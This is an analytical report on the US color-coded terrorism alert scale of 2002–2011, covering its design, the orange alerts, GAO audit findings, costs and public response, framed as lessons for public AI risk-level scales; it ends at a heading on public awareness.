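# The US color-coded terrorism alert scale, 2002–2011, and its lessons for public AI risk levels

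## Why the United States adopted a color scale for terrorism, 2001–2002

The Homeland Security Advisory System was a five-color scale on which the US government published its assessment of the terrorism threat from March 2002 to April 2011. The levels, from lowest to highest, were green, blue, yellow, orange and red. The national level started at yellow, rose to orange and returned to yellow five times, and stayed there after January 2004. Critics complained that the scale gave no usable guidance and that the public had stopped paying attention, and some suspected the administration of timing changes for political gain. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which set the level from 2003, replaced the colors in 2011 with dated, written notices.

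Companies that build artificial intelligence now assign risk levels to their own models, and other groups publish gauges of overall AI danger. Like the designers of the color scale, the people who design these ratings have to decide what each level means and what anyone should do when it changes.

### The general warnings of late 2001

The United States adopted the color scale because its earlier terrorism warnings were vague. On October 11, 2001, a month after the September 11 attacks, the FBI (2001) warned of possible further attacks "over the next several days" but named no target. It told local police to go to their highest alert. PBS (2001) reported that this was the second such warning that week and that the FBI had already sent police five or six others since September 11, including one about cropduster planes. On October 29, Attorney General John Ashcroft announced that attacks might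 come within the next week. In remarks printed by the Los Angeles Times (2001), he said the information was credible but did not include the type of attack or the targets.

The third public warning came on December 3 from Tom Ridge, a former governor of Pennsylvania whom President George W. Bush had put in charge of a new White House Office of Homeland Security. The transcript, the White House's *Gov Ridge Holds Homeland Security Briefing* (2001), shows what was wrong with the warnings. Ridge said the volume of threats had risen above the norm, but conceded that they were "very generic." He expected families to ask what they should do besides being vigilant, and said they should report suspicious behavior and otherwise use their common sense.

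A reporter then asked Ridge whether he had a framework for deciding when to issue a warning, and he called the judgment "more of an art than a science." Another said the alerts never seemed to end, since officials only issued new ones on top of the old, and asked whether people would become jaded. A warning system needs a baseline level for times when there is no particular warning. The warnings of 2001 had none, so officials had no obvious way to call an alert off.

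Ridge heard more of this about a week later in PBS's *Tom Ridge*, an interview with the anchor Jim Lehrer. Mayors had told Lehrer's program that they learned of each alert from television, and that it meant little to them because their police were already at the highest alert. The governor of Maine had said his state could not pay for what was really national defense. A newspaper in Ridge's home state had reported that he was becoming known as the man who cried wolf, and Ridge said his office worried about false alarms too. He agreed with Lehrer that the only settings were high alert and no alert. He promised a "language of alert" like the Defense Department's, in which police would know from each level what to be ready to do and which resources to deploy.

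On December 14 he told Reuters that the White House wanted a national system to rank the severity of threats, because prolonged general alerts would produce "alert fatigue." Oil & Gas Journal's *Alert fatigue* (2001) explains why energy companies welcomed the idea. On November 26 Ashcroft had told reporters about a possible threat to gas pipelines. The FBI had given the industry the same report nine days earlier and described it as uncorroborated, so trade groups ended up reassuring the press about old, unconfirmed news. One executive compared the officials to Chicken Little.

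*Ridge unveils more specific national alert system* (Government Executive, 2002) reports that the government had issued four general warnings by March 2002, and that state and local officials were calling them a drain on resources. Some of the problems came from secrecy, which a better format would not have fixed. Frank Keating, the governor of Oklahoma and a former FBI agent, recalled that officials could not brief him on one of the warnings because he lacked a security clearance. *New color-coded terror warning system now in effect across U.S.* (Fournier, 2002) quotes his complaint that telling states something bad might happen, without saying what, where or when, "does no good."

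### Who designed the scale, and from what models

Most of what is known about the scale's design comes from two sources. Kirby interviewed the two lead designers for a doctoral thesis, *A Critical Geography of the Homeland Security Advisory System (2002-2011)* (2013). For their article *Color Bind* (2007), Shapiro and Cohen, then researchers at Stanford University, spoke to an official who had worked on the system.

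John Fenzel, an Army Special Forces officer on a White House fellowship, was the principal architect of the scale. After watching Ridge struggle with reporters' questions on December 3, Fenzel promised him a public warning system within a couple of months. Bill Berger, president of the International Association of Chiefs of Police, had already asked in November for a formal scale like the military's, with five levels.

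Fenzel's team looked to the armed forces for models. One was DEFCON, the five-step scale of military readiness that runs from 5, normal peacetime, to 1, imminent nuclear war. Another was the Coast Guard's MARSEC system, in which each change of level triggers prearranged steps such as more pier inspections. Shapiro and Cohen add the terrorism warnings of the Defense and State Departments, which leave the response to senior local officials. It is less clear how much the designers drew on the military's force-protection levels, which govern how bases guard against attack. Several later writers treat those levels as the template, but Kirby found that neither designer gave them that importance.

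Whichever model had the most influence, borrowing it had a weakness. A commander who raises a base's alert level commands the people who must respond, but Ridge would be announcing levels to governors, mayors and companies that did not work for him.

Mike Byrne, a New York Fire Department captain who had joined Ridge's office, proposed the colors. Others on the team wanted numbers. Byrne knew from sorting casualties on a scale of one to three that recruits could not tell by instinct whether one was worse than three, but would not mistake red for green. He also had a precedent in the forest-fire danger scale associated with Smokey Bear, which had used the same five colors in the same order since 1974.

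Choosing the starting level was harder. Ashcroft wanted orange because he believed the country was under siege, while others preferred blue. Bush and Ridge chose yellow, which the team seriously considered labeling "new normal." Ridge made clear at the launch that yellow might last a long time. In the White House's *Remarks by Governor Ridge Announcing Homeland Security Advisory System* (2002), he said the country would not return to green until terrorist networks "of global reach" were defeated, and he could not predict when that would be. In practice, the scale therefore had fewer than five usable levels from its first day. Officials could raise the level twice, but lowering it would imply that they thought the danger of the previous autumn was passing.

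The second level was white in the draft, but Bush changed it to blue the day before the announcement. Fenzel tentatively suggested that the president wanted to upset press speculation, and Good Morning America's *Feds Plan Color-Coded Terror Alerts* (2002) had indeed revealed the plan a week earlier.

Shapiro and Cohen describe a largely thoughtful design process, rejecting the common view that officials designed the system hastily under pressure. They fault the designers for assuming that the public and local officials would trust federal announcements, and for including nothing to earn that trust or regain it.

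### What the directive laid down

Bush created the system through *Homeland Security Presidential Directive-3* (HSPD-3), dated March 11, 2002, and Ridge presented it the next day. The table gives the five levels, the risk of attack each one denotes, and some of the protective measures suggested for federal agencies. Protective measures are steps an organization takes when the level rises to reduce its vulnerability or improve its response.

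| Level | Stated risk of attack | Sample protective measures |
|---|---|---|
| Low (green) | "Low" | Rehearse planned measures, train staff, assess buildings regularly for weak points |
| Guarded (blue) | "General" | Check communications with emergency command posts, update response procedures |
| Elevated (yellow) | "Significant" | Increase surveillance of critical locations, coordinate emergency plans with nearby jurisdictions |
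| High (orange) | "High" | Coordinate security with police, the National Guard or other forces; add precautions at public events or cancel them; admit only essential staff to threatened buildings |
| Severe (red) | "Severe" | Position specially trained teams in advance, redirect or restrict transport, close public and government buildings |

The measures accumulated, so an agency at orange was also supposed to consider everything listed under yellow, blue and green. Under most circumstances, the red measures were not meant for sustained use. Ridge's example of a red response was the grounding of air traffic on September 11.

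The descriptions in the table's middle column add almost nothing to the level names. Three of the five repeat the name, and the other two replace one adjective with another. An agency head who read that yellow meant a "significant" risk and orange a "high" one would not learn what had to happen for the risk to rise from yellow to orange.

HSPD-3 does contain some general rules for setting the level. Risk covers both the probability of an attack and its potential gravity, and a higher level means more risk. Four questions guide the assessment:

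1. How credible is the threat information?
2. How far do other sources corroborate it?
3. How specific or imminent is the threat?
4. How grave are the potential consequences?

These questions are sensible, but the directive has no rule for scoring the answers. It leaves open how much corroboration is enough, and whether a grave threat with weak evidence ranks above a minor one with strong evidence. The drafters acknowledged this, writing that the decision would rest on "qualitative assessment, not quantitative calculation." Fox News' *Ridge Alert System May Be Tweaked* reports that Ridge defended the same position after the launch, telling a meeting of publishers that there would never be mathematical certainty about which information to share. His point about intelligence is fair, but it does not explain why officials could not describe each level more fully. GAO, the audit office of Congress,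 later criticized the system for undocumented procedures.

The Attorney General received the power to set the level, in consultation with Ridge and, except in emergencies, with other senior officials. That power passed to the head of the new DHS in 2003. Officials could set the level for the whole nation (a national alert), for one region, or for one industry such as airlines or banks (a sector alert). Ridge gave the example of a credible threat to a national monument, which might go to orange while the rest of the country stayed at yellow. Officials had to review each level "at regular intervals," but a raised level had no expiry date. The scale therefore only partly addressed the complaint of December 2001 that alerts never ended, because it gave the public a baseline to return to but no assurance of when the level would return to it.

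The Attorney General would decide case by case whether to announce a change of level publicly. The White House fact sheet *Governor Ridge Announces Homeland Security Advisory System* (2002) lists three purposes for these announcements: to deter terrorists, to notify police and local governments, and to inform citizens about preparations and give them what they needed to respond. A single colored level had to serve all of these audiences. Learning that the country is on guard may deter an attacker, but a police chief needs to know what to guard, and officials could not publish that without also telling the attacker.

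### A voluntary scale in a federal country

HSPD-3 bound the executive branch of the federal government, apart from military facilities, which kept their own systems. Every other agency had to adapt its existing alert system to the new scale, write its own protective measures and report on them to the president each year. The system was voluntary for states, cities and private firms.

That limit came from the country's constitutional structure. Ridge said at the launch that "the federal government cannot mandate the use of this system," and that governors and mayors had the right to ignore a credible threat or to stay on guard after it had passed. The country had some 3,300 counties and parishes and about 18,000 cities, whose police and fire services would be first at the scene of any attack, so most of the protective work that an alert called for depended on people who could decline to do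 it.

Shapiro and Cohen build their analysis on the fact that Washington cannot order a city to put officers on longer shifts. It has to persuade the mayor that, once an alert is out, protection costs less than the losses to expect without it. They see two ways to do this. The federal government can share specific information about the threat, so that local officials can judge for themselves, or it can build enough confidence in its alerts that a change of level alone raises a mayor's estimate of the danger. The color scale gave local officials little specific information and depended heavily on their confidence in the alerts.

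The argument seems sound, but it probably understates one benefit the designers had in mind. Ridge spoke repeatedly of a "common vocabulary," and shared terms have some value even for a city that disregards a particular alert. Shapiro and Cohen themselves found that state and local emergency plans gradually converged on common language after 2001, and they credited the system with helping.

### The protocols that users never wrote

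The designers had a plan for turning colors into actions. According to the official whom Shapiro and Cohen interviewed, Ridge's office would supply only the framework of five levels. Federal agencies and local officials would then have twelve months to report what they would do at each level. The Homeland Security Council, made up of the president and his senior security officials, could then choose a level, and perhaps a region, based on the actions it wanted taken. The designers expected agencies and local officials to comply because they would have written the rules themselves.

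The scheme was intelligent because it would have tied each level to a known list of actions by particular organizations. It also handled the problem of voluntary participation about as well as anything could. But it broke down almost at once, because agencies and cities had more pressing work and never produced the protocols. Shapiro and Cohen presume that each agency or city thought either that the others would contribute enough or that Ridge's office would write something acceptable itself.

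The federal side fell short as well. Fenzel recalled that his team gave the president a full set of follow-up programs and directives in July 2002, but Kirby reports that only a fraction won approval. The color chart, the first and easiest part of the plan, went into service largely by itself. James Loy, later the deputy secretary of DHS, told Kirby that the office's inbox "was on fire" every day. HSPD-3 had allowed 45 days for comments and required the Attorney General to recommend refinements to the president by day 135, which also fell in July, but the design did not change.

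### The objections of spring 2002

The first reactions were favorable. Jerry Keller, the sheriff of Las Vegas and president of an association of big-city police chiefs, said in Fournier's report that the scale was much better than what Washington had given them before, "which was not much." Berger, who had asked for such a system, was pleased too. But The Christian Science Monitor's *Color-coded terror-alert system and public safety* (2002) also reports him saying that his force had already done everything it could without specific information. If the threat was to bridges, he said, he would check his bridges.

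The written comments that arrived in late April were harsher. Shapiro and Cohen, who collected them, judge that few were positive. The American Psychological Association pointed out that words such as "low," "high" and "severe" convey different risks to different people. It also objected to combining probability and severity in one level, and proposed stating them separately. Yellow might then mean a low probability of a high-severity event. The Partnership for Public Warning, a nonprofit group that worked on emergency alerts, made the same objection and thought combining the two would confuse both the officials who set the level and the people who had to respond to it.

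A one-in-two chance of a bomb that would kill six people and a one-in-a-thousand chance of an attack that would kill three thousand both have an expected toll of three deaths. An official who weighed probability and gravity together could reasonably give them the same color, but a city would prepare for them quite differently. The first calls for immediate searches and patrols, the second more for hospital plans and stockpiles. A mayor who saw only the color could not tell which threat the city faced.

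The US Conference of Mayors had a more practical objection. It thought the scale did not give mayors the accurate and timely information they needed to serve public safety "without creating unneeded public alarm." Weeks earlier, its president, Marc Morial of New Orleans, had compared the coming system to hurricane warnings, as CBS News' *Better Alerts In The Works* noted. The comparison was popular at the time, and Berger used it too, but it made the color scale sound more specific than it was. A hurricane watch, as Morial described it, means that a storm is possible, usually within 36 hours, and a warning means that forecasters expect one within 24. Both terms refer to a definite event and a period of time, which the definition of orange does not include.

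In his launch speech, Ridge acknowledged another difference: terrorists, unlike hurricanes, can change their plans when they see a response. Shapiro and Cohen explain how this affects public trust. After a hurricane warning, everyone can see whether the storm came, but when a terrorism alert passes without an attack, the public cannot know whether the alert scared the attackers off or was a false alarm. The people who ran the color scale would therefore rarely have the chance to build a reputation by being right in public, as weather forecasters can.

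### The plan of January 2001

The federal government already had a threat scale with defined levels. *CONPLAN*, the domestic terrorism plan that six federal departments and agencies signed in January 2001, has four levels, which the FBI sets. At level 4, "minimal threat," the reported threats justify only normal contacts between agencies. Level 3 applies when intelligence or an explicit threat points to a possible attack but analysts have not yet found the threat credible. At level 2, the threat has been assessed as credible and confirmed to involve a weapon of mass destruction. Level 1 means that an attack with such a weapon has taken place.

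Shapiro and Cohen call the contrast between the two documents stark. They are right on the main point, because a change from level 3 to level 2 records a particular finding that another official with the same evidence could check. But they overstate how detailed the plan's criteria are, since most of the levels get no more than a few sentences. The plan also had a much easier task. It guided federal agencies responding to a developing incident, especially one involving nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and was never a tool for warning the public. In December 2001, Ridge was troubled by numerous threats that his analysts considered credible but that had no known target or method. Most of them would not have reached level 2.

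The older plan's levels could not simply have replaced the colors, but the drafters of HSPD-3 could have defined each color as the plan defined its levels. They could have written, for example, that orange required corroborated information about an attack within a stated period. They chose to keep their discretion. By Shapiro and Cohen's account, the older plan stayed in force until December 2004, so for more than two years the government had a scale with definitions for its own agencies and a separate public scale that lacked them.

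## The five national orange alerts and what governments did, 2002–2004

The table lists the five periods of national orange alert, with the reasons that officials announced for raising and lowering the level.

| Dates | Days | Official reason for raising | Official reason for lowering |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 10–24, 2002 | 14 | A senior al-Qaeda operative had told interrogators of possible attacks timed for the September 11 anniversary; cells in South Asia were preparing car bombs against US facilities | The anniversary had passed, and the authorities had disrupted potential operations |
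| February 7–27, 2003 | 20 | Al-Qaeda leaders were stressing attacks on apartment buildings, hotels and other lightly guarded targets | The intelligence had changed, officials had taken countermeasures, and the period around the Hajj, the Muslim pilgrimage, had passed |
| March 17–April 16, 2003 | 30 | Intelligence agencies expected attacks if the United States went to war with Iraq | A review of the intelligence |
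| May 20–30, 2003 | 10 | Bombings in Saudi Arabia and Morocco, and reports of possible attacks in the United States | Fewer warning signs, and the end of the Memorial Day holiday |
| December 21, 2003–January 9, 2004 | 19 | A large rise in the volume of threat reports, pointing to the holiday season and beyond | The threat had diminished, and the holidays and their large gatherings were over |

The alerts lasted 93 days in all, or about one day in seven from the launch of the scale to January 9, 2004. The government did not name a place in the United States in any of its reasons for raising the level. The December alert was somewhat more specific. Yim (2004), in *Homeland Security*, his testimony to a House subcommittee as a GAO managing director, noted that DHS had singled out the aviation industry and certain locations as being at particularly high risk.

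Four of the five reasons for lowering the level mention the end of a particular period, so officials often seem to have had a rough end date in mind when they raised it. They could have announced that date, although HSPD-3 did not require one. The February 2003 lowering drew political suspicion. Shapiro and Cohen count eight orange alerts up to mid-2007, including those for single sectors, and conclude that none ended because the authorities had broken up a terrorist cell. That is hard to reconcile with September 2002, when officials attributed the lowering to disrupted operations as well as the end of a particular period.

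### How officials reached a decision

GAO's *Homeland Security* (2004), an audit published that June, gives the fullest account of how DHS made its decisions once it had taken over the scale:

1. The CIA, the FBI, DHS and the Terrorist Threat Integration Center, a joint analysis office, continuously gathered and analyzed reports of possible terrorist activity. State and local police contributed information too.
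2. A DHS directorate called Information Analysis and Infrastructure Protection considered the reports under HSPD-3's four questions about credibility, corroboration, specificity and gravity.
3. DHS staff discussed with state and local officials whether the possible targets needed more security. If a target was vulnerable, DHS would consider raising the level.
4. The directorate judged whether the threat was nationwide. If so, it generally recommended that the secretary raise the national level. If not, DHS could urge particular regions or industries to tighten security without changing any color.
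5. The secretary consulted the other members of the Homeland Security Council. If they could not agree, the president would decide.

DHS officials told GAO that the secretary had consulted the council in all three alerts it audited. Before lowering the level, they considered whether the period of danger had passed and whether protective measures had reduced the threat.

This sequence shows who took part and in what order, but not how much evidence a change in the alert level required. DHS officials said they took an "all relevant factors" approach and called the process inherently judgmental and subjective. In March 2004, according to Yim, they had told GAO that they used no explicit criteria or quantifiable factors to decide on a change. By June they said they did use the criteria in HSPD-3. The two statements are compatible because the directive's criteria are four questions with no thresholds.

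GAO also found no documented DHS policy for assessing intelligence, deciding to change the alert level or telling other governments about a change, and had to rely mainly on interviews and questionnaires. A written procedure could have required officials to record how they answered each of the four questions, without turning the decision into a formula. An auditor could then have compared one alert with the next.

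Shapiro and Cohen report that in September 2003, after criticism from the Congressional Research Service, DHS tried to tighten its standard by deciding to raise the level only on "credible, detailed evidence of an imminent attack on American soil." Secretary Tom Ridge said the threshold for orange was higher because the country was safer than a year earlier. Shapiro and Cohen argue that this makes little sense, because HSPD-3 defines its levels only with adjectives and gives no baseline from which a threshold could rise.

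The December alert, three months later, was the first test of the new standard. Officials publicly justified it by the volume of reporting and by credible sources that suggested the "possibility" of attacks, which sounds weaker than detailed evidence of an imminent attack. They may have had more evidence than they could publish, but outsiders could not tell without a written record.

### GAO's questionnaires

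Two leaders of a House committee and Senator Joseph Biden had asked GAO to examine how the scale was working. Its auditors worked from July 2003 to May 2004 and studied the alerts of March, May and December 2003. They sent questionnaires to 28 federal agencies and to the emergency or homeland security offices of 56 states and territories, including the District of Columbia. Twenty-six agencies replied, which held about 99 percent of nondefense homeland security funding, as did 43 states and territories (77 percent), one of which did not follow the color scale. The auditors also visited 12 cities and counties and received questionnaires from four more, but used what they learned there only as anecdotal evidence.

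The response rate is good for this kind of survey, but some of the gaps matter. The District of Columbia, Maryland and Virginia did not reply in time, so the survey has no answers from the governments around the capital, one of the most likely targets. New York City did not answer the separate questionnaire for localities. Respondents also described their own performance, in some cases up to a year after the event.

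### Learning of an alert from the news

Sixteen of 24 federal agencies and 15 of 40 states said they learned of at least one of the three alerts from the news media before DHS told them. Six states said early media reports left state and local emergency officials too little time to prepare, including for questions from the public. Some local officials told GAO that residents had called to ask for details the officials did not have, which made their agencies look ineffective.

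DHS knew about the problem. Its officials explained that they notified the press of upcoming news conferences, and reporters then guessed the subject. In May 2003 the media reported the change in alert level before officials had decided on it. DHS had set no target times for notifying other governments.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had many ways of notifying governments and companies. The secretary held conference calls with governors, and federal building-security officers telephoned agencies. Messages also went out by e-mail and through the FBI's electronic network for police. Yim describes a secure line on which the chief executives of large companies could hear a briefing after a multistep identity check. Over the three alerts from March to December 2003, the number of agencies DHS notified directly rose from 17 to 20 of 25, and the number of states rose from 35 to 39 of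 41.

DHS was slower to produce written procedures. GAO's *Homeland Security Advisory System* (2004), a set of preliminary findings from February, reported that DHS was working on notification protocols but could not say when it would finish them. In June, DHS still had no target date, and its officials conceded that they had not made much progress.

### What the alerts left out

Risk communication specialists recommend that a warning describe the nature of the threat, where and when it may occur, and what to do about it. GAO asked agencies and states which of these details DHS had given them with each alert and which would have helped. The table shows the answers for December 2003, when DHS gave more of these details than it did with the other two alerts.

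| Type of information | Agencies that received it (of 25) | Agencies it would have helped (of 25) | States that received it (of 42) | States it would have helped (of 41) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats to a region or industry | 9 | 23 | 22 | 34 |
| Threats to a site or event | 8 | 23 | 15 | 34 |
| Timing of threats | 8 | 24 | 17 | 32 |
| Measures for preventing incidents | 7 | 21 | 23 | 27 |
| Measures for responding to incidents | 6 | 19 | 10 | 29 |

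Information sharing had improved since March 2003, when only six states received information about timing and nine about a region or industry. But only 12 of 25 federal agencies reported receiving even general information about the December threat, compared with 37 of 42 states, although HSPD-3 bound the agencies and not the states.

The advisory that accompanied the May 2003 alert, quoted by Shapiro and Cohen, was very general. It listed nuclear plants, dams, government buildings, fuel farms, gas stations, passenger trains, aircraft, bridges, tunnels, subways and financial institutions as possible targets. Its suggestions for businesses included considering caller ID for their telephones. A company could learn from the list that it might be a target, but not whether it was more likely to be one than its neighbors.

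One federal agency told GAO that it had responded to the alerts by tightening security at all its buildings, whatever their location or risk, which had spread its resources thinly. Another never heard whether Washington would stay on heightened security after the national level fell to yellow on January 9, 2004, and paid for another week of orange measures. Its confusion was understandable, because DHS had asked certain cities, along with chemical and nuclear plants, transit systems and airlines, to remain on guard after that date but maintained that they were not at orange.

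Three states said DHS had asked them to protect particular sites, some of which were no longer operating. DHS had drawn up its first list of 145 critical sites for Operation Liberty Shield, the domestic security plan for the Iraq war. It had not consulted the states because the war planning was classified at the highest levels. DHS said it later revised the list with the states' help. In another state, officials from the Coast Guard, the Army Corps of Engineers and the federal airport security agency called the state's homeland security office to ask for bulletins that DHS had sent to the state.

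### DHS's reply

GAO recommended that DHS document how it notifies agencies and states of a change in the alert level, including methods and time periods. It also recommended that DHS follow risk communication principles by giving the nature, place and time of a threat "to the extent possible," along with guidance on protective measures.

In a letter of June 8, 2004, which GAO printed with the audit, DHS agreed with both recommendations but wanted its protocols to stay flexible enough for varied circumstances. It also argued that the principles came from warnings about storms, traffic and hazardous materials, and would be hard to apply fully to terrorism because the department would rarely have threat information as specific as it or its audience would like. It worried that phrases such as "one state" could lead careless readers to take a single complaint for the general view. GAO replied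 that it had surveyed every state, counted the answers, and used such examples to illustrate them.

The department's point about specificity is strong, but it does not explain all of the gaps. The department could not pass on a date or target it did not know, and sharing some of what it did know would have exposed its sources or helped attackers adapt. Advice on how to respond to an incident, however, requires little secret intelligence, since HSPD-3 itself contains sample measures for each level. Yet only 10 of 42 states reported receiving any such advice in December. A shortage of intelligence also does not explain why an agency would learn of an alert from television.

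### What agencies and states did at orange

More than half of the federal agencies told GAO that they always operated at high security and had little to add when the level rose. In December 2003, 10 of 24 agencies mostly stepped up existing measures, and eight mostly carried on as before. The other six did some of each and introduced a few measures just for the alert.

For most of the federal government, orange meant doing somewhat more of what it did at yellow. All 24 agencies ran security patrols, and 21 increased them for the alert. All 24 also used monitoring systems such as cameras, but 16 made no change to them. Of the eight measures that agencies reported most often, escorting visitors was the only one that any agency introduced at orange, and three agencies did so.

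The states' responses varied more. Sixteen of 40 mostly strengthened existing measures, six mostly introduced new ones, five mostly made no change, and 13 did a mixture. The most common step, taken by 38 states, was to alert other officials and companies. Twenty-six increased patrols and five started them. Nine restricted parking near buildings only because of the alert, and another 16 tightened existing restrictions.

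Two states had to add many measures at each alert because they could not afford high security all year. One state did nothing extra because it knew of no specific threat to itself. One locality said its emergency staff were too busy answering 911 calls to do more.

Some places did less in response to later alerts. Shapiro and Cohen report that police in Phoenix worked twelve-hour shifts during the first alert, in September 2002, but took no such unusual measures during later ones. Utah raised its own level for the first alert and then stayed at yellow, because the later ones came without specific information. Shapiro and Cohen take this as evidence of falling confidence in the system, which is probably right for Utah. Elsewhere, doing less at orange could also mean that ordinary security had improved, as several federal agencies told GAO it had.

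Agencies and states said the extra measures made employees feel safer and served as a visible deterrent to attackers. But ten agencies and 13 states moved people or money away from normal work, and one agency said this had kept it from deterring crimes other than terrorism. Some said that staying at orange for more than a few days badly drained their security staff, an effect that agencies and states called "code-orange alert fatigue." Ridge had also spoken of "alert fatigue" in December 2001, but he was referring to a public that stops listening, while the agencies and states were referring to exhausted guards.

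DHS learned little about whether these measures worked. In December 2003, it asked 33 of 40 states what security actions they had taken, but it asked only eight how effective those actions had been.

### What orange cost

Sixteen of the 26 federal agencies reported extra costs for at least one alert, mostly for overtime and additional guards. GAO calculated that average daily costs per agency ranged from about $190 to $848,000 in March and April 2003, from $240 to $3.7 million in May, and from $190 to $1 million in December and January. Cabinet departments that protect critical infrastructure generally had the highest costs. The agency that averaged $3.7 million a day would have spent about $37 million over the ten days of the May alert.

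Nearly all the agencies that reported costs spent less than 1 percent of their homeland security funding for the year on the March and May alerts combined. Of the 15 that reported costs for both the first and the last of the three alerts, 11 spent less per day on the last. Five of these 11 said they had been raising their everyday level of security, so each alert required fewer extra measures. Part of the expense had therefore moved into the permanent budget.

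GAO considered these figures reliable only for showing general ranges and trends, and warned against adding them up. Most were estimates, and although six agencies took some of their figures from their accounting systems, five of those six had serious flaws in their financial management. Agencies that reassigned guards often recorded no cost, even when other work suffered.

The state and local cost figures are even less reliable. Congress had provided money to reimburse states and cities for guarding critical sites, and 40 states submitted costs for the March and May alerts. State agencies' shares ranged from about $7,900 to $8 million and local shares from about $2,800 to $28 million. The claims excluded training and equipment, and some places that had spent money never applied. One state estimated that the March alert had cost $3.7 million but could validate only about $1.3 million.

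Two much larger estimates circulated. On March 27, 2003, the US Conference of Mayors estimated that the nation's cities were spending an extra $69.5 million a week. Only 145 of its 1,185 member cities had answered its survey, which did not explain what to count as extra spending. The Conference did not check the answers and published them less than halfway through the alert. In December a director at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, estimated that an orange alert cost the nation $1 billion a week. He had divided Congress's appropriation for Operation Liberty Shield by the operation's length in weeks. An appropriation is not the same as spending, and the operation included wartime measures that an ordinary alert would not involve.

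GAO concluded that neither estimate was an adequate basis for judging the burden. No reliable national total exists, so the officials who kept raising the level could not compare the cost of the alerts with whatever protection they provided, and nobody can make that comparison now.

### Red in the national exercises

The national level never reached red, but officials rehearsed it. Congress had required a series of exercises, called TOPOFF for "top officials," in which federal, state and local agencies practiced responding to a terrorist attack. TOPOFF 2 took place in May 2003 and TOPOFF 3 in April 2005. *A Review of the Top Officials 3 Exercise* (2005), by the DHS Office of Inspector General, quotes the official summary of TOPOFF 2. According to that summary, it was unclear which protective actions specific agencies should take at red, and many agencies did not understand what others might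 do at the various levels. The inspector general found the same problem in TOPOFF 3.

The confusion seen in 2003 was still there two years later, in an exercise on which one DHS office alone had spent about $21 million. This is more serious than the original confusion, because exercises are meant to expose such gaps. OIG blamed the lack of any system for tracking problems between exercises until they were solved, and recommended that DHS set one up. Shapiro and Cohen consider the episode exceptionally strong evidence that the scale caused confusion, because the participants were following a script and red is the level at which protective action matters most. The protocols that agencies and cities were supposed to write in 2002 would have answered the participants' questions.

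### Police and crime in Washington

Nearly all of this evidence consists of what officials said they did. One study offers an outside check in Washington, D.C., whose government had not returned GAO's questionnaire. *Using Terror Alert Levels to Estimate the Effect of Police on Crime* (Klick and Tabarrok, 2005) uses the alerts to measure whether police reduce crime. Cities with more crime hire more police, so a simple comparison can make police look useless or even harmful. The alerts changed police presence for a reason unrelated to crime. During an alert, the Washington police increased patrols, lengthened shifts, opened a joint command center and switched on cameras around the National Mall, the area of monuments and museums near the Capitol.

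Klick and Tabarrok collected the police department's daily crime reports from March 12, 2002, to July 30, 2003. The reports covered 506 days, four alerts and 55,882 crimes, or about 110 a day. After adjusting for the day of the week, they found about seven fewer crimes a day during alerts, a 6.6 percent drop.

The drop in crime was concentrated where extra police were most likely to have been. In the police district that contains the Mall, the White House and the Capitol, crime fell by 2.6 a day from an average of 17, or about 15 percent. In the other six districts together, the fall was too small to distinguish from chance, and there was no sign that police had left those districts exposed. Violent crime did not change. Thefts of cars and from cars fell most, as one would expect if more officers on the street caused the drop. Klick and Tabarrok put the fall in these thefts at 43 percent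 in the Mall district, but they seem to have divided by the average during alerts. The fall is closer to 30 percent of the implied level without an alert.

Klick and Tabarrok found little evidence that crime fell because frightened tourists stayed away and left thieves with fewer victims. They estimated tourist numbers from midday ridership on the Metro, the city's subway, when most passengers are visitors rather than commuters. Ridership averaged 116,000 on ordinary days and 113,000 during alerts, a difference that could easily be chance. Accounting for ridership reduced the estimated drop in crime only from about seven crimes a day to six. Hotel occupancy was, if anything, slightly higher during alerts. Burglary, which is not a crime against tourists, also fell in the Mall district, by about 15 percent, though the statistical evidence for this is weaker.

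The size of the police increase is the least certain part of the study. Klick and Tabarrok heard unofficially that the department switched from three eight-hour shifts to two twelve-hour ones, which would put 50 percent more officers on the street at any time. The police would neither confirm nor deny this. The article also gives the first alert as September 10–14, 2002, but it lasted until September 24, and the article starts the second alert three days late. If Klick and Tabarrok used those dates in their calculations, they counted about 13 alert days as ordinary ones, which would probably make the measured effect too small.

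The alerts were also public, so some thieves may have stayed home because they expected more police, whatever the police actually did. Even so, the pattern across districts and types of crime is hard to explain unless officers were visibly doing something different. The crime figures are good evidence that the Washington police acted on the alerts, although they were free to ignore them.

Klick and Tabarrok caution that this finding does not easily apply to other cities. Police in Washington could guess without a detailed warning that attackers might strike the White House or Congress, but police in Phoenix had no such obvious targets. The figures show only that in one city an orange alert put more police where they were most needed, with a fall in car theft as a side effect. They do not show that the extra patrols stopped any terrorist.

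## How the public responded, 2002–2009

Critics often said that the color scale had desensitized the public. This could mean that people did not know the current level, did not believe it, did not act on it, or felt nothing when it changed. Each problem would need a different remedy. People who do not know the level need a better announcement, while people who know it and do nothing may need advice, or may be right to do nothing. Desensitization also implies that responses weakened over time. Repetition did not cause the weak response if people responded as weakly to the first alert as to the fifth.

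### Where the best-known figures come from

Shapiro and Cohen report in one sentence that 73 percent of respondents could name the current level, 57 percent thought the system provided useful information, and 9 percent had changed their daily routines because of the alerts. The figures come from three polls that different organizations conducted over ten months, so they don't describe a single group.

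The 73 percent comes from a Harvard School of Public Health poll. Blendon, Benson and colleagues (2003) published its full questionnaire in *Readiness*. The 57 percent comes from a poll by the Pew Internet & American Life Project and the magazine *Federal Computer Week*, which Pew Research Center (2003) summarized. Rainie's *Questions and Data* (2003) gives its exact wording. Neither questionnaire asked whether people had changed their routines because of the alerts, so the 9 percent must come from the third poll in Shapiro and Cohen's footnote, by Fox News and its polling firm, Opinion Dynamics.

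| Result | Pollster and dates | Sample | Question | National level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73% named the level | Harvard, March 21–25, 2003 | 1,007 adults | Which color or alert level the country was under, with all five read aloud | Orange |
| 57% found the information useful | Pew and *Federal Computer Week*, August 5–11, 2003 | 1,001 adults | Whether the system gave useful information for deciding "what precautions to take" | Yellow |
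| 9% changed their routines | Fox News, January 7–8, 2004 | Not given by Shapiro and Cohen | Not quoted by Shapiro and Cohen | Orange |

Pew asked whether the system gave people information they could use to choose precautions, which was a demanding test. Fifty-seven percent said it did, a surprisingly good result for a scale that offered so little of that information, and 38 percent said it did not.

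### Whether people knew the level

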